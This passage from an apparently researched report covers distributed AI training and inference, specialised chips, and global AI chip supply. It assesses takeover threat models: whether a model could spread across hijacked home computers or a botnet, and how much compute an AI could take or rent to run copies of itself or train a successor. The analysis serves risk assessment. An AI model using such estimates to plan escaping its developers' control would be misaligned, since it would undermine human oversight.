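Several newer methods reduce communication further. Sites can send different parts of the model at different times and keep training while the data is on its way. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes a method that lets the copies of the model differ slightly after an exchange, so the sites spend less time waiting.

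Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated long-distance fibre links to find out how precise the updates have to be. A tiny model trained to completion needed five bits per value, while a 70-million-parameter language model early in its training needed only about one. The few bits that set the scale for whole groups of values have to arrive intact. An error rate of one in a million in those bits ruined the language model's training run. Nobody has measured how much precision a large language model needs late in training.

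### Training across distant data centres

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two uses of these methods. Large companies can connect their own distant data centres, and communities of smaller participants can train a model together over the internet.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over connections of two to five gigabits per second. The training was more than 20 times as fast as conventional training over the same distances. In simulations with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary data parallelism. Models trained in the two ways scored almost the same on benchmarks, at 64.1% and 64.4%.

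The new version lets sites finish their rounds at different times. A central program combines whatever updates have arrived, gives more weight to sites that have processed more data, and lets late sites catch up. This allows sites with chips of different generations to work together and limits the damage from breakdowns. If each chip fails once a year, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) simulated such a cluster and found that it did useful work 88% of the time when divided into eight independent groups, compared with 58% for the best conventional method.

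The new method was also tested with extra computers added partway through a run. In one test, four times the usual number of computer groups were available for half of the work. Perfect division of the work would have cut training time to 62.5% of normal, and the new method cut it to 62%. Ordinary data parallelism cut it only to 80%, and when the number of groups doubled or rose by less, training took longer than with no extra computers. A developer that gets more hardware could therefore use it in a training run already in progress. However, the models had only two billion parameters, and each extra group was a whole cluster of data-centre chips.

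### Training over the internet

The largest training run completed over the public internet is probably the one that produced Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model. Participants who could join or leave at any time trained it on 1.1 trillion tokens, with an average of about 17 contributing to each round (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). A program checked whether each participant's update improved the model, to keep cheats from spoiling it.

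The participants sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, encoding each in two bits plus a label for its position, and saved the rest to add to later rounds. This cut each upload from 288 GB to about 2 GB. They synchronised for 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of training, so their chips were busy 94.5% of the time. INTELLECT-1, a smaller model from 2024, needed more than eight minutes of synchronising for every 38 minutes of training.

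Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% scored by Meta's Llama 2 70B. It did somewhat worse than Llama 2 on several tests of common sense. Meta trained Llama 2 in a data centre on almost twice as many tokens, but that model dates from 2023. The result is good evidence that training over the internet works, though Covenant-72B was far weaker than the best models of 2026.

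DiLoCo requires each participant to hold the whole model, so each needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, estimates that eight cost about $50 an hour. His team at the company Macrocosmos instead tried pipeline parallelism, dividing a 100-billion-parameter model among 16 chips that cost as little as $1.25 an hour each. The run used three copies of the model, on a total of 48 chips in five data centres. The team compressed the data passing between the chips 64-fold.

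Between pauses for synchronising, Orion-100B trained at about 65% of the speed of the same chips in one place. The pauses took up 18% of the time, so its overall speed was a little more than half that of the chips in one place. The team stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens. At the same speed, training on two trillion tokens would take more than seven years. More copies would shorten this, but nobody has shown how well the finished model would perform.

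Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for every token, which gives these totals:

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute in FLOP | Time spent training rather than synchronising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 82% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10^23 | 94.5% |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 | 82% |

Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, which came out in 2025. The compute used in decentralised training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

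Epoch AI thinks frontier-size training runs are technically feasible over the internet but doubts that anyone will bring together enough computers this decade. Folding@home peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. A network that powerful could complete a training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to GPT-4's, in 100 days if it lost no time to communication.

### Reinforcement learning spreads more easily

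Some kinds of training need less communication between machines. In reinforcement learning, which developers use to train reasoning models, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Most of the computing time goes into generating the attempts, which separate machines can do independently.

A machine that generates attempts must download the model's weights, but it sends back only text. The weights of a 32-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, total 64 GB and take about eight and a half minutes to download at one gigabit per second. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes. The machine can keep working while new weights arrive, because training still works with attempts from a version of the model that is a few updates old.

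The company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in this way to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. Generating attempts at problems took four times as much compute as updating the weights. Prime Intellect raised this ratio partly by discarding problems on which every attempt scored the same, since the model learns nothing from them.

As reinforcement learning takes up more of AI training, scattered computers can do more of the work. But a central group of chips still has to update the weights, and every machine that generates attempts has to run the whole model. Prime Intellect trained its next, larger model, INTELLECT-3, in one place.

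### Running copies on scattered machines

Once a model has been trained, its copies need very little bandwidth. An instance that writes 50 tokens a second produces about 200 bytes of text each second, so a 60-megabit home connection could carry the output of more than 30,000 instances. A team of agents could therefore work from many places with hardly any loss of speed, unless they had to exchange large files.

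Memory limits how well scattered computers can work as one machine. To produce a token, a chip has to read all the weights used for that token. A model with a trillion parameters takes up a terabyte (1,000 GB) at one byte each. Fetching that much over a one-gigabit-per-second connection could take more than two hours for a single token. The weights therefore have to be in fast memory on the chip or on others closely connected to it. Models that use only some of their parameters for each token read less, but they still need all the weights in fast memory, because the next token may use different ones.

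A high-end home graphics card has 32 GB of memory, so it would take at least 32 of them to hold such a model. Each computer could hold a few layers and pass its results to the next, as in pipeline parallelism. Each transfer involves little data, but every token has to go through all 32 computers in turn. If each transfer takes 30 milliseconds, the model produces about one token a second, and a 10,000-token answer takes almost three hours. The computers could work on other answers in the meantime, so the network could run many slow instances at once, but not a fast one.

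This makes it much less plausible that today's largest models could spread over the internet as Yudkowsky imagined, by taking over poorly defended computers and using them as one larger mind. A large current model could not train a much better successor on home computers in any reasonable time. The botnet of 350,000 computers that Sotala describes could hold about 11,000 copies of a one-terabyte model, but only if every computer had a 32 GB graphics card, and the copies would run very slowly.

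Smaller models could spread much more easily. The Qwen model that Wang and colleagues used in their experiments has 27 billion parameters, so it takes up 27 GB at one byte per parameter and about 14 GB at four bits. It fits on one good graphics card, so each suitable home computer could run its own copy at full speed. Teams of such copies can do useful work, although a single copy is far less capable than a leading model.

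A large model would do better in data centres, even ones far apart, than on ordinary computers. A server with eight B200 chips, the minimum for taking part in Covenant-72B, has more than a terabyte of closely linked memory and can run a trillion-parameter model by itself. How widely such a model could spread therefore depends mostly on how many of these servers it could get, and hardly at all on how many ordinary computers are online.

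## What specialised chips add

Most servers that can hold a large model use general-purpose AI chips, which handle every part of the work reasonably well. Chip makers now also sell chips designed for just one part of the work. These can save money, and some let a single instance write several times faster, which running more copies cannot do.

The work has four main parts, and each has a different bottleneck:

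| Part of the work | Main bottleneck | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Arithmetic, and data moving between chips | More arithmetic units, faster links |
| Reading a prompt | Arithmetic | More arithmetic units |
| Writing an answer | Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its memory | Faster memory |
| Running tools and code | The speed of ordinary processors | Higher clock speeds |

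### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Before answering, a model processes the prompt in a phase called prefill. For an agent, the prompt includes its instructions and everything it has done so far. The model can process all these tokens at the same time because they already exist. It then generates its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it, in a phase called decode.

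Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters at one byte each, so its weights take up 70 GB. Nvidia's H100 chip can read 3.35 terabytes of memory per second, according to *SPAD* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2025). The chip has to read all 70 GB to write each token, which takes 21 milliseconds and limits one instance to at most 48 tokens a second. The arithmetic for each token takes only about 0.14 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

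With a prompt of 2,000 tokens, the chip still reads the weights only once, in 21 milliseconds, but does 2,000 times as much arithmetic, which takes 280 milliseconds, so faster memory would hardly help. Training is similar, since the chips use each weight on many tokens at once.

Zhang and colleagues simulated an H100 running a model with 176 billion parameters. Cutting the chip's memory bandwidth by 40% slowed prompt processing, which took only 17% longer. Halving its arithmetic power made generating the response take only 22% longer. In each phase, the operator is paying for expensive hardware that adds little speed.

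### Fast thinkers or numerous ones

An operator can use the idle arithmetic capacity by running many instances at once, as a batch. The chip reads the weights once to generate the next token for every instance in the batch. But it also has to read each instance's own cache of results saved from earlier tokens. Each instance therefore slows down as the batch grows.

Suppose a server has eight H100s, with 640 GB of memory and a combined bandwidth of 26.8 terabytes per second. It runs the 70 GB model, and each instance has a 2 GB cache. Leaving out the time the chips need to exchange results, these are the highest possible speeds:

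| Instances | Tokens per second for each | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 372 | 372 |
| 10 | 298 | 2,980 |
| 50 | 158 | 7,880 |
| 100 | 99 | 9,930 |
| 250 | 47 | 11,750 |

The same hardware can run 250 slow instances or one that is only eight times as fast. This is a much worse tradeoff than the one Aschenbrenner cited, in which 125 copies could be replaced by one that runs 25 times as fast.

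Real systems show the same pattern. Morph's *InferenceX, explained* lists a test in which the model Kimi K3 generated 220 tokens a second for a single agent on Nvidia's B300 chips. In a busier setup, each user got 50 tokens a second while each chip handled 6,083 tokens a second, although that total may include prompt tokens.

Memory also limits the number of instances. Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, ran up to 25 agents at a time on two H100s. With 15 agents, the system found 99% of the earlier tokens it needed in the cache, and each agent's model wrote 30 tokens a second. With 20 agents, the caches no longer fitted in memory, so the system had to keep recomputing them, and each model's speed fell to 17 tokens a second. With 25, it fell to 10. If all the agents were writing at once, going from 15 to 25 would cut their combined output from about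 450 tokens a second to 260.

AI companies let customers choose between speed and price. Chips cost the same per hour whatever the batch size, so each token costs more when batches are smaller. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (jianyuh, 2026) compares large batches to a metro bus and small ones to a race car. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a standard price of $50 per million output tokens, with half that price for customers who can wait and double for Fast mode. For an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's *Fast mode* advertises up to 2.5 times the standard speed.

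### A small model drafts and a large one checks

Speculative decoding makes a single instance faster without new chips. A model normally needs nine sequential passes to write nine tokens (*Self-Orchestrating Language Models*, 2026). But it can check several proposed tokens in one pass, because it can read them together, like a prompt. So a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them. The system keeps only the guesses before the first one that fails.

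This need not lower the quality of the answer. Suppose the small model gives the word "cat" an 80% chance of coming next, while the large model gives it 60%. The system then accepts a proposed "cat" three times in four, so it appears 60% of the time. After a rejection, the system picks a replacement from the words to which the small model gave a lower probability than the large model did. The final text follows the large model's probabilities exactly.

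*Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) gives an approximate formula for the gain:

speedup ≈ [(1 − α^(k+1)) / (1 − α)] / (1 + k × c)

Here α is the chance that a guess passes, k is the number of guesses per round, and c is the time a guess takes as a fraction of the time a check takes. If α is 0.8 and k is 5, each round produces 3.7 tokens on average. If a guess takes 5% as long as a check, the model generates text about three times as fast. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports a typical speedup of two to three times.

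Text generation remains partly serial under speculative decoding. If each guessed token has an 80% chance of being accepted (α = 0.8), even unlimited, instant guesses would produce only five tokens per round on average, because one wrong guess invalidates all the guesses after it. The method also helps less with large batches, which leave little spare computing capacity for checking guesses.

The gain also depends on the software. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) reports a 1.61× speedup on consumer hardware, but three other sensible-looking arrangements made the model slower. In some cases, the small model's software took longer to produce a guess than the large model took to write a token. In others, the system checked the guesses one by one.

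### Separate chips for each phase

An operator can also use one set of machines to read prompts and another to write answers. Forys, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated this with a fixed supply of power in *When Does Disaggregation Pay?*. Splitting the two phases let the system do up to 1.82 times as much agent work, compared with 1.29 times as much for chatbots. Giving each phase its own kind of chip raised the best result for agents to 2.06 times. Most of the gain seems to come from dividing the work rather than redesigning the chips.

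Zhang and colleagues designed a pair of such chips and tested them in simulation. Their prompt chip has more arithmetic units and cheaper memory than an H100, processes prompts 8% faster and costs 52% less. Their answer chip keeps the fast memory but has less arithmetic power. It generates answers at 97% of the H100's speed, with a power rating 28% lower. A data centre with both kinds would cost 19% to 41% less for the same performance. The same money would pay for about 1.2 to 1.7 times as many instances, but none of them would run noticeably faster.

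These savings depend on how much of the work is prompt reading, and researchers disagree about that. Forys and colleagues found that splitting the phases helps only when there is a lot of prompt reading, and they expect agents to reread a growing history at nearly every step. Yuan and colleagues found that a cache makes most of this rereading unnecessary. With enough memory, writing took 91% to 98.6% of the model's time. If a company bought many prompt chips for its agents, better caching might leave those chips mostly idle.

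In April 2026, Google announced separate versions of its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) for training and inference, the first such split in the programme's history, according to Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks*. Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs* describes the training version, TPU 8t, as having more arithmetic power and faster links between chips. Up to 9,600 of them work as one unit, with nearly three times the computing performance of the previous generation's unit.

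The inference version, TPU 8i, has more memory bandwidth than its predecessor and three times as much on-chip memory. Google says it delivers 80% more performance per dollar. Both versions can do either job. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes two systems that Google added later, one for very long prompts and one for confidential work.

### Chips with very fast memory

The largest gains in writing speed come from chips that keep the model's weights in on-chip memory. According to Nvidia, its Groq 3 chip has a memory bandwidth of 150 TB per second, about 45 times that of an H100. But each chip holds only 500 MB, compared with 80 GB for the H100, so a rack needs 256 of them to hold 128 GB.

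The independent tester Artificial Analysis measured one of these racks running Gemma 4, a model with 31 billion parameters. The model generated 3,431 tokens a second after a prompt of 100,000 tokens, and about as many after a prompt of 10,000. Nvidia says today's most popular agent tools run at around 60 tokens a second.

Memory bandwidth is no longer the bottleneck at this speed, because at one byte per parameter the rack could read the whole model more than a million times a second. The chips have to combine their partial results many times for each token, and with small batches, starting each transfer can take longer than sending the data. Nvidia's software therefore plans every transfer in advance, down to the clock cycle, so the chips don't need to send each other requests for data.

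A trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter would fill eight racks of Groq hardware, or about 2,000 chips, whereas a single server with eight B200s can hold it. Nvidia therefore combines Groq chips with its general-purpose ones. The general-purpose chips can read the prompt, or they can store the caches and do the calculations that use them, while the Groq chips do the rest. In a third arrangement, a small model on the Groq chips drafts tokens for a large model on the general-purpose chips to check.

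Nvidia claims the combination can produce up to 35 times as much output per megawatt with trillion-parameter models, according to StorageReview. That is far more than the doubling in Forys and colleagues' simulation. Nvidia's figure probably applies at speeds general-purpose chips can barely reach, where their output is very low. daily.dev reports that operators could charge as much as $45 per million tokens for the faster service.

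Cerebras makes a single chip out of a whole silicon wafer. In February, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) announced a small coding model that writes more than 1,000 tokens a second on Cerebras chips, but noted that general-purpose chips remain the cheapest way to produce tokens for most uses. By August, OpenAI was also running a leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on Cerebras chips. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) lists its speed as up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times the standard speed.

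| Model | Hardware | Tokens per second | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | Not stated | About 54 (750 divided by 14) | Developer |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | Cerebras | Up to 750 | Developer |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark (smaller) | Cerebras | More than 1,000 | Developer |
| Gemma 4 31B (smaller) | 256 Groq 3 chips | 3,431 | Independent tester |

General-purpose chips can also reach such speeds. Harris (October 2026) reported in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* that, on Nvidia's general-purpose Blackwell chips, GPT-6 Astra can write up to eight times faster than in its standard mode. The eightfold and 14-fold speedups are for different models, so comparing them doesn't show how much the Cerebras chips add. But much of the gain clearly comes from how an operator runs a model.

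Fast capacity is also scarce. Cerebras's chief executive said in November that demand for Ultrafast far exceeded supply and that OpenAI had limited its use, according to Sina Finance's *Cerebras首席执行官：公司难以满足OpenAI Ultrafast容量要求* (2026). The cloud company Gimlet plans to add capacity by installing 100 megawatts of Cerebras hardware and aims for up to 3,000 tokens a second, according to Lagonsin's *Gimlet & Cerebras to deliver AI inference at speed* (2026).

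### The rest of the task

By Amdahl's law, the time an agent spends on other work limits how much writing faster can speed up a whole task. Suppose an agent spends 30% of a task reading prompts, 50% writing and 20% running tools. If it writes ten times as fast, the task takes 30 + 5 + 20 = 55% as long as before. That makes the task about 1.8 times faster, and instant writing would make it only twice as fast.

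Real tasks vary enormously. Yuan and colleagues found that tools took between 2% and 29% of the time, depending on the task. In *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026), local tools took 39% of the time on coding tasks and 62% on questions that required searching a collection of documents. *AgentCgroup* (2026) also counts the time it takes to set up a coding agent's working environment, which leaves the model with only 40% to 45% of the total. Applying Amdahl's law to these figures gives very different gains:

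| Task | Share of time in the model | Speedup if the model is 10 times as fast | Speedup if the model is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | About 97% | 7.9 | 33 |
| Coding | At most 61% | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Coding, including set-up | About 43% | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Searching documents | At most 38% | 1.5 | 1.6 |

In the most extreme cases, a better AI chip makes almost no difference. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025) describes a chemistry agent that used an ordinary program to work out the shapes of molecules. With heavy molecules, this program took up 85% of the agent's running time on one computer and 88% on another with a more powerful AI chip, and the total running time was about the same on both.

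Developers can also work on the other parts. While preparing its fast coding model, OpenAI cut the overhead of each exchange between the user's computer and its servers by 80%. *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (2026) found that the speed of tools depends most on the processor's clock speed and little on memory delays. Clock speeds have risen only slowly since the mid-2000s, so tools may be hard to speed up without rewriting them.

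### Could an AI redesign its own hardware?

In the passage that AI Impacts republished, Bostrom suggested that a digital mind might have hardware it could reconfigure for each new task, while much of a brain's structure stays the same from birth. One existing type of reconfigurable chip, the field-programmable gate array (FPGA), can be rewired by loading a new file. But the switches that make this possible take up space and slow the signals, so an FPGA is generally slower than a chip with the same circuits built in permanently.

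To get the full benefit, an AI would have to design a new chip and have a factory make it. Vahdat writes that hardware takes much longer to develop than software, and that Google had anticipated the demand for inference several years before its two new TPUs appeared. A very capable AI might finish the design much sooner, but as Forethought noted, updating factories and printing chips takes many months.

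The work may have changed by then. Nvidia had planned a chip called Rubin CPX for reading prompts, but in 2026 it presented the Groq racks, which speed up writing responses, and StorageReview concluded that they had replaced the earlier plan. Zhang and colleagues reduced this risk by making sure each of their chips could also do the other's job, a protection that a chip designed for one narrow subtask would lack. When they changed the models and the mix of work in their simulation, the chips still saved 11% to 43%.

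A new chip also needs software that uses it well. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026) gives the example of AMD's MI355X, which produced 192 tokens a second with one model in February 2026 and 3,660 in May. Three changes to a piece of open-source software had made the same chip 19 times faster. In another test, an Nvidia chip produced 4.4 times as many tokens in a rack of 72 closely linked chips as in an ordinary server of eight.

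An AI can match hardware to its work much faster by rewriting software than by designing chips, and companies already use AI to do this rewriting. According to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), GPT-5.6 helped make itself cheaper to run, and OpenAI cut the price of one version by 80% and another by 20%. OpenAI's models also helped tune the software behind Astra's Ultrafast mode. An AI could get some of the benefit of reconfigurable hardware by sending each subtask to a suitable existing chip, as Gimlet's software does.

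### Serial speed and takeoff

If people think at 100 tokens a minute, as Aschenbrenner guesses, the standard version of GPT-5.6 Sol already thinks about 30 times as fast as a person, which is the speed Davidson and Houlden assumed. The Ultrafast version would think about 450 times as fast. Extra copies can't speed up a single chain of reasoning, but the Ultrafast version would finish one of ten million tokens in less than four hours, compared with just over two days at standard speed.

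In Davidson and Houlden's equation, with compute for experiments fixed, making every researcher 14 times as fast would speed up progress 3.7-fold, while having 14 times as many researchers would speed it up only 2.2-fold. But if writing takes up only half of each AI researcher's time, writing 14 times as fast makes the researcher less than twice as fast and speeds up progress only 1.4-fold. Writing 14 times as fast speeds up progress more than having 14 times as many researchers only if writing takes up more than about 86% of each researcher's time.

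A developer with a fixed number of chips has to choose between running more instances and running each one faster. On the eight-chip server described earlier, if writing took up all of the AI researchers' time, the equation implies that progress would be fastest with about 50 instances at 158 tokens a second each. Progress would be only 12% to 15% slower with ten instances or 250, but a single instance at full speed would make less than half as much progress as 50.

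Speed becomes more valuable if Trammell is right about the parallelisation ceiling. If a developer has the tools to keep only ten AI researchers usefully busy, ten instances at 298 tokens a second would make progress almost 40% faster than 50 instances at 158, because 40 of the 50 would contribute nothing.

Faster writing is already changing some research. OpenAI's researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results the next morning. With Ultrafast, OpenAI sees them getting through several rounds in a working day. Because each round can build on the last, three rounds a day could be worth much more than one round with three times as many experiments. This works only for short experiments. Long training runs need faster training chips, and Google says it built TPU 8t to cut the time needed to develop a leading model from months to weeks.

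## How much computing power an AI system could obtain, and how quickly

In his resource bonanza scenario, Yudkowsky assumed that there would be a large reserve of computing power for an AI to take or rent. Ordinary computers are of little use to a large current model, so that reserve would now have to consist of AI chips in data centres. Researchers have fairly good estimates of how many of these chips exist and who uses them, so it is possible to estimate how big a jump the hardware would allow.

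### The world's stock of AI chips

AI chips vary greatly in speed, so Epoch AI counts them in H100 equivalents. It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the number an Nvidia H100 can perform. A Google TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026).

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. Data centres need time to install new chips, so only 12 to 16 million were probably running. The higher figure assumes that chips are running three months after they are sold, and the lower one assumes six months.

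The world's stock of AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling about every seven months, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. At that rate, chips less than a year old provide about 70% of the stock at any time. The figures in Voronoi's *Ranked* imply that makers shipped about 4.5 million H100 equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. If the stock triples again in 2026, as Epoch AI expected in May, it will reach about 60 million H100 equivalents by the end of the year.

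Longer-range forecasts are less certain. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that the electrical capacity of the world's AI data centres will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 by 2031, or roughly 65% a year. Compute would grow faster, because newer chips do more work per watt.

### Who owns and uses the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone has about 5 million H100 equivalents, a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Chinese companies had about 1.16 million, or 6%, according to New York Times figures in the newsletter post *Weekly*.

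The companies that train the leading models often don't own their chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent virtually all of theirs from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has to share its parent company's chips with cloud customers and other Google products. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how many chips each laboratory was using in December 2025. The last column compares these estimates with the 16 million chips that may have been running.

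| Laboratory | H100 equivalents | 90% confidence interval | Share of running chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

These figures imply a limit on any sudden jump in an AI's computing power. If OpenAI had obtained every AI chip running in the world at the end of 2025, its computing power would have grown about ninefold. It quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and at that pace it would grow ninefold in about 19 months. An AI that started on a training cluster of 100,000 H100s could increase its computing power at most 160-fold. Only an AI that started on about a thousand chips could get the 10,000-fold increase that Yudkowsky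 described, and it would need most of the world's AI chips to do so.

A leading company's room for a jump in computing power is also shrinking. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year, while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute could hardly grow faster than the world's supply of chips.

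### How much is free to rent

Rental prices give some idea of how scarce idle AI chips are, since there is no public count of them. Idle chips were very scarce for most of 2026. One index of short-term rents for Nvidia's B200 rose from $4.29 an hour in January to $6.01 in October, according to a Chinese news report (龙, in *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰*).

The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply in the chip rental market in late November. SpaceX, which rents out chips in its own data centres, cut its price for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, adds that Anthropic will not renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips. SpaceX is offering them to new tenants at about $5 an hour. In The Information's *Some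 AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers say some AI start-ups are quietly trying to offload servers they no longer need.

The 50,000 H200s are a large offer for this market, but they amount to only about 0.3% of the AI compute running at the end of 2025. Renting them would cost $2.2 billion a year, and the new tenant would have to wait until early 2027 to use them.

More AI chips may become available in 2027. Parekh quotes a JPMorgan forecast that makers will ship 23.3 million that year, up from 16.3 million in 2026. New US rules also stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in South-East Asian data centres, which may send some of those chips to American customers.

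Other chips are idle because they lack electricity, so an AI could not use them however good it was at hacking. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) reports that Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion worth of Nvidia racks in August and about $3 billion worth in each later month, and that it stores many of them in warehouses because some of its data centres don't have enough power to run them.

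At short notice, a customer can get far fewer chips. Epoch AI found that cloud companies often rent customers hundreds, or a few thousand at most, for weeks or months. Amazon's cloud business initially let customers reserve 512 GPUs for up to two weeks, and Google's let them reserve up to 1,024 of its TPUs, in some cases only six hours ahead. These limits date from around 2025, before the market became so tight.

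A thousand H100s working at 30% of their maximum speed would need more than ten years to do 10^26 FLOP, roughly the computation used in the largest training runs. But the same chips could run many copies of an existing model.

### How many copies a cluster can run

Training a model takes about six FLOP per parameter for every token, and running it takes about two. Suppose a model has N parameters and its developer trains it on D tokens in T seconds. The cluster then performs 6 × N × D / T operations per second. If it could run the finished model equally efficiently, its output would be:

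tokens per second = (6 × N × D / T) / (2 × N) = 3 × D / T

The number of instances a training cluster can run does not depend on the model's number of parameters, because a bigger model takes more computing power to run but also needs a proportionally bigger cluster to train it in the same time. A cluster that trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days could produce about 5.8 million tokens a second, enough for 580,000 instances at 10 tokens a second each.

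But writing answers uses chips less efficiently than training does. About 2,700 H100s running at 30% of maximum speed could train a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days. Those chips would fill about 340 of the eight-chip servers described in the last section. Each server could run 250 instances of the model, each producing 47 tokens a second, so the whole cluster could run about 84,000 instances and produce 4 million tokens a second.

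So total output falls to about two-thirds, and the number of instances falls to a seventh. The servers have no memory left for more instances, even slower ones. Agents spend part of their time waiting for tools, so an operator could partly get around this limit by moving the saved data of waiting agents to cheaper memory.

*We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* reaches a higher number of instances with the same kind of model. devrandom assumed that Meta's 24,000 H100s could each produce 2,000 tokens a second, for a total of 48 million, which is enough for 1.2 million instances at 40 tokens a second each. Most of the difference comes from the size of the cluster, which is nine times as large as the one above. At 250 instances per server, Meta's cluster would run 750,000 instances. It could have trained the model in about ten days.

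Davidson and Houlden estimate a similar number of human-equivalents, a million, but for a company with more than a thousand times the computing power of the 90-day cluster. They also allow each human-equivalent more than a hundred times as much computing as an instance of the 70-billion-parameter model uses to write 47 tokens a second. The number of human-level workers a cluster can run therefore depends mainly on how large a model has to be, and how much it has to write, to do a person's work. Nobody knows either for AI research as a whole.

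The same server figures give a rough idea of how many copies of the 70-billion-parameter model other amounts of hardware could run, counting every H100 equivalent as one H100:

| Hardware | H100 equivalents | Instances at 47 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud reservation at short notice | 1,000 | 31,000 |
| H200s on offer from SpaceX | 50,000 | 1.6 million |
| OpenAI's chips, end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 54 million |
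| All AI chips running, end of 2025 | 16 million | 500 million |

If a model used ten times as many parameters for each token, the same chips could run roughly a tenth as many instances, but a thousand rented chips could still run about 3,000. An AI would need much less hardware to run many copies of itself than to train a better successor.

### Reassigning a developer's own chips

The quickest way to give an AI more hardware is for its developer to move chips from other work. The chips are already running and the weights are in the right data centres, so new instances start within minutes, though stopping other jobs safely and rearranging the software might take hours. Anthropic has spent years building software that assigns work to different kinds of chips across several cloud companies (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), so it may be able to move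 chips between jobs more easily than most developers.

OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training in 2025 and the other half to serve customers, according to Epoch AI. It could therefore roughly double its research compute by cutting off every customer. A new model that started on 100,000 of OpenAI's chips could increase its compute about 17-fold if the company gave it every chip it has, but all other research would also have to stop.

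Cutting off customers would be very expensive. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $900 million a week. A company might accept that loss for a few weeks if it expected to gain an enormous lead over its rivals, but its customers would notice at once.

### Adding new capacity

A developer that wants more chips than it already has must usually wait. Epoch AI estimated how long, using data up to about mid-2025:

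| Main step | Investment in compute | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Less than $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

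The wait for computing power grows by about a year for each tenfold increase in scale, though some projects are faster or slower than this. xAI built its first Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion will probably take four to five years.

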